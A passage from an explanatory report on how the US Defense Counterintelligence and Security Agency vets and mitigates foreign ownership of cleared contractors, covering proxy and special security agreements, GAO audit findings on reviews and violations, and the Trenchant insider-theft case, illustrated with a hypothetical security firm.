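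Contractors may have influence or access without paying or lending the company anything. A foreign firm that runs Marlow Gate's email could learn which testers are working on the military project and when they travel. A recruiting firm could put forward a candidate who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. This is partly why the form requires the names of such firms, however small their contracts.

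DCSA can address this kind of influence by requiring changes to the arrangement, such as ending a contract or resolving a problem debt, and may not need to restrain any shareholder.

### What DCSA can check

DCSA can act on any information that suggests FOCI, even if the company answered no to every question on the SF 328. It also needs outside information because the form has no question about a foreign country's record of espionage.

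Company documents can reveal wrong answers on the form. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that DCSA often requests articles of incorporation, bylaws, shareholder and voting agreements, and side letters that grant special rights. It also commonly asks for a table of every investor. A side letter may show, for example, that an investor described on the form as passive can veto the budget.

Listed companies also have public ownership records. Investors who acquire more than 5 percent of certain classes of shares must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company attaches copies of those reports to the SF 328. DCSA can compare the reports with the company's answers on the form. Most of these records don't exist for a private company like Marlow Gate.

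When a cleared company begins negotiating a foreign takeover, it must also hand over the loan, purchase and shareholder agreements, along with reports it has filed with other federal agencies.

The owners of a private fund are harder to check. Marlow Gate can see that the Delaware fund owns 55 percent of its shares, but it has to rely on the fund to tell it about the Brazilian company. Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* reported that the revised form will require investors to give detailed information about their own investors and sources of money to the companies they invest in. This requirement will probably catch careless funds more often than dishonest ones, because a fund that wanted to hide an investor could leave it out, and DCSA might have nothing to check the fund's answers against.

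Unwritten agreements are even harder to find. The form's definition of an "arrangement" includes oral ones, so a company must disclose, for example, a promise made over dinner to consult a foreign investor before hiring a new chief executive. DCSA is unlikely to learn of the promise unless someone who was at the dinner reveals it.

### Penalties for false answers

A company that leaves questions unanswered or gives false or misleading answers can lose its clearance or fail to get one. It may also become ineligible for certain government contracts.

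Lying on the form can also be a crime, because Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code prohibits knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The person who signs the SF 328 must have authority to bind the company, and a witness must watch them sign. This makes it difficult for a chief executive to claim later that a junior employee filled in the form without permission.

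The signer certifies only that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge and belief, so an honest mistake is not a crime. If the fund lied about its investors and Marlow Gate's chief executive believed it, the chief executive would not have committed a crime by repeating the lie. The Brazilian company did not sign the form, and US prosecutors might struggle to prosecute it. Marlow Gate could still lose its clearance, because the Brazilian company would still have power over it.

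## How do proxy boards and special security agreements restrain a foreign owner?

A foreign owner normally controls a company through its board of directors, so the US government's main remedies change who sits on the board and who chooses its members. The owner always keeps its investment, but how much say it keeps depends on the type of agreement.

### The five instruments

After DCSA finds that a company is under FOCI, the company has 30 days to propose a plan to mitigate it, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for government officials. DCSA responds within another 30 days. It also gives the agencies that buy from the company 30 days to object in writing.

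A plan to mitigate foreign ownership usually relies on one of five instruments. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, although the last two are almost equal in strength.

| Instrument | When DCSA may use it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner keeps | What information the company may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot appoint a director | The existing directors | Its shares and votes | Anything its clearance covers |
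| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company | The owner's representative and at least one outside director, among others | Its votes and its seat | Anything its clearance covers |
| Special security agreement (SSA) | The owner controls the company | Typically three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | A minority voice on the board | The most sensitive categories only with special approval or an exemption |
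| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | At least three proxy holders, and anyone they appoint | Legal title to the shares, the financial benefit, and a say in a few major decisions | Anything its clearance covers |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Trustees, and anyone they appoint | As under a proxy agreement, but without legal title | Anything its clearance covers |

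A board resolution is a formal promise by the directors. Suppose the Danish software company that owns 8 percent of Marlow Gate has no right to a board seat. Marlow Gate's board would pass a resolution identifying the Danish company and its shares and excluding it from classified information, much as it could exclude a director who did not need access. The board would confirm to DCSA every year that the resolution was still working. According to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by the consultancy ISI, DCSA uses a stricter form of this resolution more often than any other plan.

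If the Danish company gained the right to appoint a director, DCSA could ask for a security control agreement instead. The board would then include the Danish representative and at least one outside director, whose job is to protect security. The outside director would be a cleared US citizen with no earlier tie to Marlow Gate or the Danish company.

The other three instruments are for owners who control the company. Under a special security agreement (SSA), the owner keeps a minority of board seats. A proxy agreement removes the owner from the board and passes its votes to cleared US citizens. A voting trust does the same but also transfers legal title to the shares. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) reports officials as saying that companies chose between a proxy agreement and a voting trust largely for tax reasons. In August 1994, 33 companies had SSAs, 15 had proxy agreements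 and 6 had voting trusts.

Officials say that an SSA "mitigates" foreign control, whereas a proxy agreement or voting trust "negates" it. If a foreign government controls the owner, the Defense Department cannot give a company under an SSA a contract involving the most sensitive information without a waiver from the Secretary of Defense or a delegate. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust does not need the waiver.

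DCSA can combine instruments or reject the one a company proposes. In exceptional cases, it can give a limited clearance to a company that cannot or will not accept any instrument, if the contracting agency shows that the company's access is essential to the contract.

### Choosing the directors

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, outside directors and proxy holders must both be US citizens who live in the United States and are eligible for access to classified information at the level of the company's clearance. They must also be "completely disinterested", with no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. A retired executive of the owner or a former consultant to the company would fail this test. DCSA may also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on.

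An outside director has to keep the foreign owner away from the company's classified work, while a proxy holder has to keep the owner from running the company at all.

The foreign owner picks the first candidates, but none of them can take office until DCSA approves. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, sent nominees a questionnaire, according to its *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees*. In a sample letter to a nominee, the agency said that an outside director would have a director's normal fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests and would also be responsible for carrying out the security agreement.

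The owner has less influence over later appointments to a proxy board. Under DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template that the agency adapts to each company, the remaining proxy holders nominate a replacement when one of them leaves, and the owner may not suggest candidates. The owner has 20 days to veto a nominee and need not give a reason. If it vetoes three nominees in a row, the third takes office with DCSA's approval unless the owner appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause.

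The owner can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, after giving DCSA at least 20 days' notice, but not over a business disagreement. It can also ask DCSA for permission to remove a proxy holder who has broken the agreement, including by failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

### The government security committee

Every instrument except the board resolution requires a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any company officers on the board who have clearances. The owner's representatives can help set the budget as members of the full board, but they do not normally sit on this committee.

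The committee makes sure that the company has security policies and follows them, and that someone promptly investigates and reports any violations. It also oversees export-controlled information, which is often unclassified but which the company may need a government licence to share with foreigners. A technology control officer advises the committee on exports.

The facility security officer is the committee's main adviser on classified information, and management can't appoint or replace this officer without the agreement of the committee's chair. GAO found a case in which the security officer at a company with an SSA wanted a new procedure and the company's president refused. The officer went to the outside directors, who ordered the change and let management believe it had been their own idea. GAO noted that a less confident officer might never have gone to them.

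The committee's chair sends DCSA a report every year on how the company is carrying out the agreement. The report describes every breach, deliberate or accidental, and any changes in management or ownership. Under the proxy template, the chief executive submits the report jointly with the chair. It must also list the company's classified contracts, foreign creditors and significant foreign sources of income, and confirm that the records of contacts with the owner are in order.

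DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss breaches, practical problems and whether the controls need to change. Under the proxy template, the owner, chief executive and chief financial officer also attend. The owner can use the meeting to complain that a rule is obstructing ordinary business.

### The four supplements

DCSA can require up to four supplementary plans for dealings between the company and its foreign parent, because changes to the board do not stop an engineer from emailing a colleague at the parent. The plans are separate documents so that DCSA and the company can change them without renegotiating the whole agreement. DCSA does not treat the agreement as final until it has approved the plans it requires.

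Suppose a Dutch cybersecurity group buys all of Marlow Gate, which is still working on its Secret military project.

The technology control plan limits what foreign employees and visitors can see. If a Dutch engineer came to Baltimore to discuss a product for banks, Marlow Gate might give the engineer a distinctive badge and an escort, and restrict access to the area where staff discuss the military project. Under the proxy template, a "visit" can be a meeting anywhere in the world, and a designated proxy holder must approve it.

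The electronic communications plan covers email, telephone and video calls, and computer networks. Marlow Gate would diagram which networks it shared with the Dutch group and which it protected from it. It would probably need its own email server. It would also have to explain who could administer its computers remotely, because a Dutch technician with an administrator's password could read files without visiting Baltimore.

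The affiliated operations plan covers services and business that the two companies share. The proxy template has different rules for different arrangements:

- DCSA must approve the plan before the companies share any employees, or before one provides services such as payroll to the other outside a normal commercial contract.
- The government security committee can approve a commercial contract between the companies by majority vote, but must add it to the plan within ten days and send the plan to DCSA.
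- The committee can also let both companies use the same outside accountant or lawyer, but DCSA can make it reverse that decision.
- Marlow Gate must tell the government customer if it uses the group's technology on a classified contract, unless the customer has declined such notices.

The facilities location plan keeps the companies physically apart, and they generally cannot share an address. DCSA may allow them offices close together, and can ask for maps and floor plans before deciding.

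These plans still allow a lot of contact. GAO reported that one company with a proxy agreement recorded 1,912 telephone contacts with its owner's representatives in a single year. The plans are meant to make such contact visible and limit it to permitted subjects.

### Marlow Gate under a special security agreement

Under a special security agreement, the Dutch group can put one or two of its own people on Marlow Gate's board. These "inside directors" need no clearance and can be Dutch citizens. They can argue for and vote on higher prices, new products or a smaller office, but they cannot see the list of weaknesses in the military supply system.

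The size of the board affects how much power the outside directors have. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the usual range of sizes. The smallest board has three outside directors, one company officer and one inside director, so the outside directors win 3 to 2 if they vote together. The largest has two officers and two inside directors, who could outvote the three outside directors 4 to 3.

Marlow Gate's chief executive and operations director are cleared US citizens, but they may be reluctant to vote against the group that owns the company. The Defense Department's manual requires outside directors to outnumber inside directors. DCSA decides, based on the risks, whether outside directors must also form a majority of the whole board.

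Even if the outside directors lost a vote, the rest of the board could not authorise the group to see classified information. It could, however, understaff the military project or shift Marlow Gate towards other work. The outside directors could object that this would harm a classified contract, but a bad motive may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary business judgment.

Under an SSA, the owner can also still obtain a lot of technology. GAO found two US companies whose foreign owners used export licences to obtain unclassified technology that was vital to the companies' competitive positions. The companies' managers had not wanted to share it. One of the companies later competed for an Army contract against its own owner, which was offering the company's technology.

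The Dutch group might also be able to ask for the results of Marlow Gate's tests on a bank's network, if export rules and the bank's contract allowed it. An SSA restricts access to classified and export-controlled information, and those results may be neither.

### The most sensitive information

Now suppose a defence agency wants Marlow Gate to test a Top Secret system. The company would need a higher clearance, and the SSA would create an additional obstacle. It restricts access to "proscribed information", which covers:

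- Top Secret information
- special access programmes, which have stricter controls than their classification level normally requires
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence work
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material
- material used to secure government communications

Before giving a company with an SSA any of this information, the government normally has to make a national interest determination, a finding that the access is consistent with US national security. The contracting agency explains why the company needs the information, and DCSA makes the determination. If another agency controls the information, DCSA must also get that agency's agreement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls compartmented information, the Energy Department controls Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency controls communications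 security material.

Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations that binds the agencies, the controlling agency has 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information. If it asks for more, it must send an update every 30 days until it decides. Suppose the Top Secret system contained both intelligence and communications security material. If the intelligence office agreed before the National Security Agency did, Marlow Gate could start on the intelligence material while it waited for the NSA. If an agency refused, Marlow Gate could not see that agency's material, and DCSA would have to consider whether the SSA was still adequate.

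The determination can cover a single contract or a programme, and normally remains valid when the contract or the SSA is renewed. The government must reconsider the access if the foreign ownership changes materially, a new threat appears or Marlow Gate's security record falls below satisfactory.

If the group were British, Marlow Gate would not need the determination. Section 842 of a 2018 defence law, Public Law 115-232, exempts a company with an SSA if all its foreign parents are in countries that US law treats as part of the US defence industrial base. These countries are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other restrictions in the SSA would still apply.

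### Marlow Gate under a proxy agreement

The Dutch group could avoid the determination by accepting a proxy agreement. It would choose three candidates who, once approved by DCSA, would join the board and cast all the group's votes. The group's own people would leave the board. The Defense Security Service explained in its guidance that, under a proxy agreement, the parent's officers and directors cannot be officers or directors of the US company.

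The proxy holders could appoint and remove other directors without consulting the group. If the group wanted Marlow Gate to drop military work and sell software to banks, it could no longer vote for the change. The proxy holders may discuss the business with the group, but they must tell DCSA immediately if they think the group is improperly trying to influence them.

The group would keep control of some decisions about the investment itself. Under the template, the proxy holders need its written approval to:

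- sell the company's capital assets or business
- pledge or mortgage its assets, except to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements
- merge, reorganise or dissolve the company
- file for bankruptcy

The group can also start these transactions. If it asks in writing for Marlow Gate to be sold, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to approve a sale, after consulting the group to make sure the sale complies with US law. This lets the group leave an investment it cannot manage. In the meantime, the proxy holders must try to protect the group's legitimate economic interests, and an independent auditor examines the accounts every year. The group receives the audit report after the proxy holders have removed anything it is not allowed to see.

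Marlow Gate would have to be able to survive without the group. If it depended on the group's loans and sales staff, it might have to find other finance and hire its own salespeople before DCSA would agree.

In return, Marlow Gate could compete for any classified contract without a national interest determination. A group that wanted to combine Marlow Gate's technology and staff with its own would probably still prefer a special security agreement. A proxy agreement would suit a group that mainly wanted the profits, or one that needed Marlow Gate to have regular access to Top Secret work.

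Large companies use proxy agreements too. Leonardo DRS, a US defence company with an Italian parent, signed an amended one in March 2025 with its parent, two intermediate holding companies, the proxy holders and the Defense Department (Leonardo DRS, 2025).

### Claroty's public-sector subsidiary

Security software firms also seek these arrangements. Claroty protects computer systems that control physical equipment, such as building systems and connected medical devices. In April 2025, it appointed Jen Sovada, a retired US Air Force colonel, to run its public-sector business and said it was working toward a "FOCI-mitigated subsidiary" (Claroty, 2025, copy published by OrangeSlices AI).

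Sixteen months later, on August 4, 2026, Claroty announced that it had set up Claroty Public Sector LLC, an independent subsidiary for all its federal, state and local government work. *Claroty Sets Up Public Sector Subsidiary, Pursues FOCI Mitigation* (Smith, 2026) reported that the subsidiary was part of the company's efforts to mitigate foreign influence. Those efforts were still under way, according to Intelligence Community News' *Claroty Public Sector launches*. Neither report identified the foreign interest or the mitigation instrument Claroty wanted.

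Putting the government work in a subsidiary could limit the disruption. If DCSA accepts the separation, only the subsidiary may need special directors and communications rules, and the rest of Claroty can keep selling to factories and hospitals as before. The subsidiary can also do government work that doesn't require a facility clearance. In September, Claroty (2026) announced that the subsidiary's government product complied with the FBI's rules for criminal justice information.

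### Can directors be independent if the company pays them?

The foreign owner chooses the first outside directors or proxy holders, and the company it owns pays them, so they might avoid asking awkward questions for fear of losing a comfortable position. GAO found reasons for concern when it examined 14 companies in the early 1990s.

At two companies with proxy agreements, a proxy holder was also the chief executive. One of these executives received about $272,000 a year for the two jobs, compared with a proxy holder's fee of $50,000. This person had also been a director of a joint venture with the foreign owner and had not told the government. When investigators looked into possible breaches at that company, the proxy holders cited their fiduciary duty and refused to let them interview employees without company supervision.

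At another company with a proxy agreement, the foreign owner rejected a strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. The rules at the time gave the owner no role in approving the plan.

Many other directors did very little. Most of them attended four meetings a year and left the daily checks to the facility security officer, who was an employee of the company. When officials suggested closer monitoring to the directors of two companies, some of the directors flatly refused. They said they had held important positions in government and industry, and that such detailed work was not their role.

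GAO's findings show that a director can meet the formal test of independence and still fail to restrain the owner. But the findings are 30 years old, GAO did not choose its 14 companies at random, and it did not try to establish whether any owner had obtained secrets.

Some current rules limit the owner's leverage over proxy holders. Under the proxy template, the proxy holders and the owner negotiate pay at the start, DCSA receives the terms, and nobody can change them during a proxy holder's tenure. This prevents the owner from offering a raise for cooperation or threatening a cut. Proxy holders may not form other relationships with the company or the owner unless the agreement permits them. The company and the owner must also cover the cost of claims against proxy holders, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so proxy holders have less reason to fear a lawsuit for defying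 the owner.

The template also requires proxy holders to act in the US national interest, and in the interests of the company and its shareholders only where these are compatible with the national interest. Under this wording, a proxy holder would find it hard to defend obstructing investigators for the company's sake.

The older SSAs that GAO examined were particularly weak on dismissal, because they let the owner replace any director for any reason. At one company, the owner removed two presidents in a row. The first said he was removed because he tried to enforce the SSA. The owner and the outside directors blamed poor business results instead. The Defense Department then drafted wording that required government approval to remove a director.

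Owners now complain that problematic outside directors are hard to remove. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (2025), the lawyers Brower and Capito describe this difficulty and warn that such directors may complain to the government about improper control. Protection from removal is inconvenient for an owner with a bad director, but it also allows a good director to report the owner.

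Passive directors are a harder problem. The proxy template requires at least four meetings a year, and each proxy holder agrees to attend at least half of those to which they are formally called, so a holder could meet the attendance rule by attending two meetings a year. The template also requires their best efforts, but DCSA would find a lack of effort much harder to prove than an absence.

A 1993 government survey cited by GAO found that the most successful directors had their own ways of checking whether the company was following the agreement, while those who relied mainly on management were less successful. GAO recommended that directors interview some employees who had met the owner's staff and supervise an annual security inspection. The Defense Department agreed with the general aim but preferred to encourage directors to do more, although both it and GAO had seen directors reject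 such encouragement.

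## How well does the clearance system protect what it guards?

Nobody knows how many leaks the clearance system prevents. It finds and corrects hundreds of security faults a year. But DCSA reviews far fewer companies than Defense Department policy calls for, and it depends on companies to disclose their foreign ties.

Most of the recent evidence comes from the audit that GAO published in April 2026 after 18 months of work. GAO examined DCSA's records and interviewed officials and industry representatives. In April and May 2025, it held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about 24 percent of the total. Each of the four regions had one group for the representatives who review companies, one for computer security and counterintelligence specialists, and one for managers.

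The focus groups are good evidence of the problems reviewers face but weak evidence of how common those problems are, because GAO counted a group as reporting a theme if a single participant mentioned it. The participants also had a stake in the answers, and all 12 groups said that more staff would reduce risk.

### Reviews and staff

A Defense Department manual sets a baseline for how often DCSA should review each facility. Facilities that store classified material or operate under a FOCI mitigation agreement are due every 12 months, and the rest every 18 months, although DCSA can adjust these intervals for risk. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review. DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, about 38 percent of that number.

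| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | All industrial security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | 400 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | 412 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | 394 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | 403 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | 479 |

The first two figures for reviews are low because of the pandemic, when DCSA monitored companies remotely instead. Reviews rose by 30 percent between 2023 and 2024 with almost the same number of field staff. The figures don't show whether the reviews became shorter.

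At the 2025 rate, DCSA would need about 32 months to review all 12,500 facilities once. If it reviewed them in turn, Marlow Gate would wait that long for a review due after 18 months.

DCSA tries to visit the riskiest companies first. Its software gives each facility a risk score based on 17 indicators, and ten focus groups said they gave priority to companies working on critical technologies. DCSA also considers foreign ties. Its 2024 guidance treats more than 18 months without a review as a key risk for a facility under FOCI, compared with three years for a facility cleared to Secret.

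Late security reviews appear to weaken protection. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. If an on-time review of Marlow Gate would have found two vulnerabilities, a review one year late might find three to five.

In 2023 DCSA told the Defense Department that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. It preferred to solve this by adding 436 field staff over several years. By September 2025 the office of the responsible under secretary had not adopted that plan or either of the cheaper alternatives. Officials there said DCSA had not tied its request closely enough to policy requirements, and that they lacked the data to go further. DCSA did gain 76 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025, but 42 of them went to headquarters, partly for a new duty to vet other defence contractors.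 The field workforce was only 3 percent larger than in 2021.

The under secretary's office was considering longer intervals between reviews for some facilities and giving more of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Longer intervals would be an honest admission that the present target cannot be met, but they would also make DCSA's record look better even if it made no more visits.

### Violations and vulnerabilities

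A security violation is a failure to follow the operating manual that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. DCSA recorded 815 that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. GAO gives the shares by type:

| Type of violation | Share of the 815 |
|---|---|
| Data spill | 58.9% |
| Improper storage | 11.5% |
| Access breach or unauthorised disclosure | 6.5% |
| Physical loss | 6.3% |
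| Improper physical transfer | 5.6% |
| Other, or not yet decided | 11.2% |

In a data spill, classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Suppose a Marlow Gate tester returns from the defence contractor's site and emails a colleague a description of one of the secret weaknesses. Both are cleared to know about it, but the company's email server is not approved to hold it. The company would have to report the spill and clean it up, even if no outsider read the message.

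Many of the 815 violations were probably accidents of this kind. GAO did not say how many let an unauthorised person see something secret, so the total can't be read as a count of leaks.

Companies reported most of the violations themselves. That is encouraging, because a firm that wanted to avoid trouble could often have kept quiet about a misdirected email. But self-reporting also makes the figures hard to interpret, since a company that reports five spills may have better security than one that reports none because it isn't looking for them.

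By September 2025 DCSA had closed 576 of the violations, after an average of 67 days. It closed about 77 percent of those within 90 days, though two took more than 500. The remaining 239 had been open for an average of 101 days.

DCSA counts vulnerabilities separately. These are weaknesses in a company's security programme that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In September 2025, 1,032 were still open after a review. The largest groups concerned:

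- security procedures (231)
- training and briefings (204)
- decisions and records about who has access (162)
- reports to the government (137)
- computer security (111)

The former Marlow Gate tester who was still on the access list would fall into the third group. Most of these faults are similarly mundane, but a hostile insider could use an outdated access list as easily as a broken lock.

About 78 percent of the open vulnerabilities were no more than 90 days old, while one had been open for over 1,000 days. A company can pass a review with several minor faults, so DCSA's 99 percent pass rate is weak evidence of how secure a particular company is.

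GAO considered the data reliable enough for its purposes, but people who use DCSA's data system told GAO that the information in it was often inaccurate or missing, partly because companies do not have to keep all of it up to date. The system also cannot show trends over time, so DCSA staff have to export the data and work them out themselves. Headquarters publishes no annual report on these trends, so it is unclear whether the 815 violations are an improvement on earlier years or a deterioration.

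National averages can also hide regional differences. Officials in the Mid-Atlantic region, one of four, said that they had about 45 percent of all the facilities under FOCI, so a problem specific to foreign-owned companies could be serious there and barely noticeable nationally. Nine focus groups wanted better analysis of trends. DCSA is building a new data system but does not expect to finish it until fiscal 2028.

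The Defense Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which were to give regional staff better analytical tools, decide what to do about the staff shortage, evaluate DCSA's centre for companies that store no classified material, and consult users about the new data system.

### Companies that store nothing

DCSA gives the least attention to companies that store no classified material, which are the closest match to AI customers. In 2019 it set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center to oversee many of them, so that regional staff could concentrate on companies with vaults and classified computers. The centre is responsible for about 5,000 facilities, none under FOCI. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, or about one person for every 86 facilities.

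All 12 focus groups criticised the centre. Participants said it had too few experienced staff and gave companies slow or formulaic answers. One complained that every facility the region took over from the centre was "a mess". Eight groups said reviewers need to visit in person, and one participant estimated that visits turned up 90 percent of deviations from the rules.

The centre's own leaders agreed that it was understaffed, so that criticism does not come only from regional staff, who may be inclined to blame a headquarters office that took over some of their work and left them to deal with the resulting problems. The leaders said they could count their output, such as alerts sent to the regions, but struggled to measure whether this work made companies more secure.

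DCSA planned to raise the centre's workload from 100 remote reviews in fiscal 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal 2026, with eight extra people on loan from the regions. This will reach many more companies, but a remote reviewer sees mainly what the company chooses to send.

The companies' own inspections don't reliably fill the gap. Participants in six groups said that an inadequate self-inspection usually meant a reviewer would find problems, and some described companies that treated self-inspection as a formality. Six groups also said that many insider threat programmes were ineffective. When a reviewer asked about the programme at a five-person firm, which may have had few other options, the answer was "we look at each other and that's it."

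### Foreign ties that companies did not report

GAO's 2026 audit did not test whether companies disclose their foreign ties on time, but GAO had looked at that question in July 2005, when the Defense Security Service still ran the system. It examined 27 companies' files, visited nine field offices and spoke to officials at eight of the companies. The files were not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often companies failed to report.

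The cases it found are still informative:

- One company took 21 months to report a subcontract it had awarded to a foreign firm.
- Another hired a foreign national as its president and did not report it. A government representative noticed nine months later, on the company's website.
- A third had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before the government knew. GAO's auditors discovered it during their own work.

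In the last two cases, the government found out largely by luck. Neither company had hidden the facts very well, and one had published the president's name. A company trying to deceive the government would presumably have been harder to catch.

Even when companies promptly reported a foreign acquisition, protections were sometimes slow to take effect. One company told the government that a foreign buyer had acquired it, then apparently operated for at least six months before any mitigation agreement took effect. Another operated for two months without one. Officials at both said their companies had kept their clearances throughout, although the manual at the time required the government to suspend them. GAO did not report that either foreign owner had obtained secrets.

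The field staff were poorly equipped to investigate. They had to trace chains of ownership and read loan agreements, but the agency required no financial or legal training. Some relied on internet searches because they had no access in the field to commercial company databases. Staff in offices with few foreign-owned companies had little chance to learn from experience, which may remain a problem because such companies are spread unevenly across the regions.

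The agency also did not know how many companies were operating under mitigation agreements. It kept central records for the three strongest types, while records of the rest were in paper files around the country. The Defense Department told GAO that fewer than 3 percent of cleared companies had any mitigation in place, but GAO could not see how the department had reached that figure. GAO warned that the agency was running the process on "blind faith". The department rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the eighth, arguing that the existing process was sufficient.

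Several things have improved since 2005. The manual then set no deadline for reporting a change in foreign ties, but companies now have to tell DCSA when they begin talks that could lead to foreign ownership. DCSA now has a central data system, though a flawed one, and its regional officials can estimate what share of the foreign-influenced facilities they oversee. It also offers online training for outside directors and proxy holders.

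The rule on suspension has become more lenient. In 2005 some field offices suspended a clearance as soon as they learned of unmitigated foreign influence, while others rarely did so if the company was cooperating. The current rule is closer to the second practice, since it can let a company keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith. A six-month gap like the one GAO found might therefore not break any rule today.

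The process still depends on self-reporting, which can be slow even when companies are honest. Industry representatives told GAO for the 2026 audit that an update such as a change of ownership could take a year to be approved in the data system. A company can submit only one change at a time. If Marlow Gate gained a Danish shareholder in March and appointed a new chief executive in May, it might have to wait until the first change was approved to enter the second.

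### The Trenchant case

Ownership checks do nothing to prevent theft by a trusted employee. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and some of its allies. Williams admitted stealing eight components of these tools and selling them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted that he had cost the company $35 million.

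Williams stole the hacking tools between April 2022 and August 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. The US Treasury said that the broker, Operation Zero, then resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user (The Stack, *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US*).

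Williams, who had sold Trenchant's code to a Russian broker, oversaw the company's own inquiry into the leak, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), an account based on court documents. Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and Williams became general manager that same month. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee's improper use of the internet. Williams signed another contract with the Russian broker in June 2025, for $500,000. He confessed that August, when FBI agents confronted him with their evidence.

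Trenchant dismissed one of Williams's subordinates. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, prosecutors said Williams stood by while the employee took the blame.

The case does not clearly prove that the NISP failed. In announcing the sentence, the government did not say whether Trenchant had a facility clearance. Williams's lawyer told the court that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones, and the charges concerned trade secrets, not espionage. The case is still an unusually close parallel to privileged AI security access, because a senior member of a firm that had good reason to possess exploits stole them.

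An examination of Trenchant's owners would not have exposed Williams. Its parent was an American defence contractor, and the Russian broker owned no shares in Trenchant, had no seat on its board and had no contract with it. Williams dealt with the broker privately under a false name. Trenchant could have answered every question on the SF 328 truthfully while he was selling its products to Russia.

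A background check when Williams was hired would probably have helped little. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, on a team that tested security products for classified networks. In 2016, about six years before the first sale, he joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. Later checks on his finances might have turned up unexplained payments. His expensive watches and holidays were weaker evidence, because he earned more than $775,000 in 2024 and could plausibly afford them.

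The clearance rules might have kept him from serving as the company's senior management official, who must normally be a US citizen. An Australian general manager would have needed an exception or left that role to someone else. But he began stealing more than two years before his promotion. Even if a citizenship rule had stopped him, it would have been by coincidence, because Australia was one of the countries he betrayed.

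Organisational vetting could have been more useful if it had examined the company's internal controls. Williams could see all the activity and logs on the secure network, so he was well placed to notice if anyone was watching him. He also supervised the person looking for the thief. A reviewer could have asked beforehand who would monitor the most privileged users and who would investigate if suspicion fell on senior management. If Trenchant had answered that its parent company would, it would have had a procedure to follow in October 2024. This would not have prevented the early thefts, but it might have shortened the last ten months of theft.

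Many smaller companies would struggle with the same questions. At Marlow Gate, the operations director runs the insider threat programme and owes that job to the chief executive, who is also the majority owner. Nobody in the company is in a good position to investigate the chief executive.

### Why nobody can count the leaks prevented

The number of violations DCSA records depends on how hard the agency looks for them and how much companies admit. If DCSA hired 400 more reviewers, the total would probably rise at first, even as security improved. A fall in the total could mean that companies have become more careful or that DCSA has stopped visiting them.

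Correcting a fault does not necessarily prevent a leak. When Marlow Gate removed a former tester from its access list, it closed a gap that the tester might never have used. Across thousands of companies, some such corrections have very likely stopped a theft, but nobody can identify which ones.

The figures leave out spies who haven't been caught. Trenchant learned from the FBI that its tools were leaking, about two and a half years after the leaks began. In 2023, a count of known thefts from the company would have found none, although the leaks were already under way.

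Deterrence is just as hard to observe. A hostile government might decide not to buy an American missile-parts maker because it expects DCSA to take away its control of the firm, or a company with an embarrassing investor might never seek a sponsor for a clearance. These would be some of the system's greatest successes, but they leave no record. The same rules may also drive away harmless investors and capable small firms, and those losses go unrecorded too.

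Researchers cannot measure how well the clearance system works in the usual way, by comparing cleared companies with similar uncleared ones, because a company may not lawfully receive classified information without a clearance. Ordinary software firms would be a poor substitute, since foreign intelligence services have less reason to target them.

DCSA's finding about late reviews comes closest to a comparison. It suggests that reviews keep companies' security from slipping, but the companies that wait longest are not chosen at random. DCSA tries to visit the riskiest facilities first, so those that wait longest should have been safer to begin with, and the figures could understate the effect of delay. But some companies may wait longer because they are remote or their local DCSA office is short of staff, and those circumstances could affect their security in other ways.

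DCSA could review a few hundred randomly chosen companies each year, regardless of their risk scores. It would then have an unbiased estimate of how common security faults are and could tell whether they were becoming rarer. It would still have to rely on counterintelligence work, and sometimes on luck, to find out whether anyone had exploited those faults.

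## Can foreign-ownership vetting work for companies that hold no classified information?

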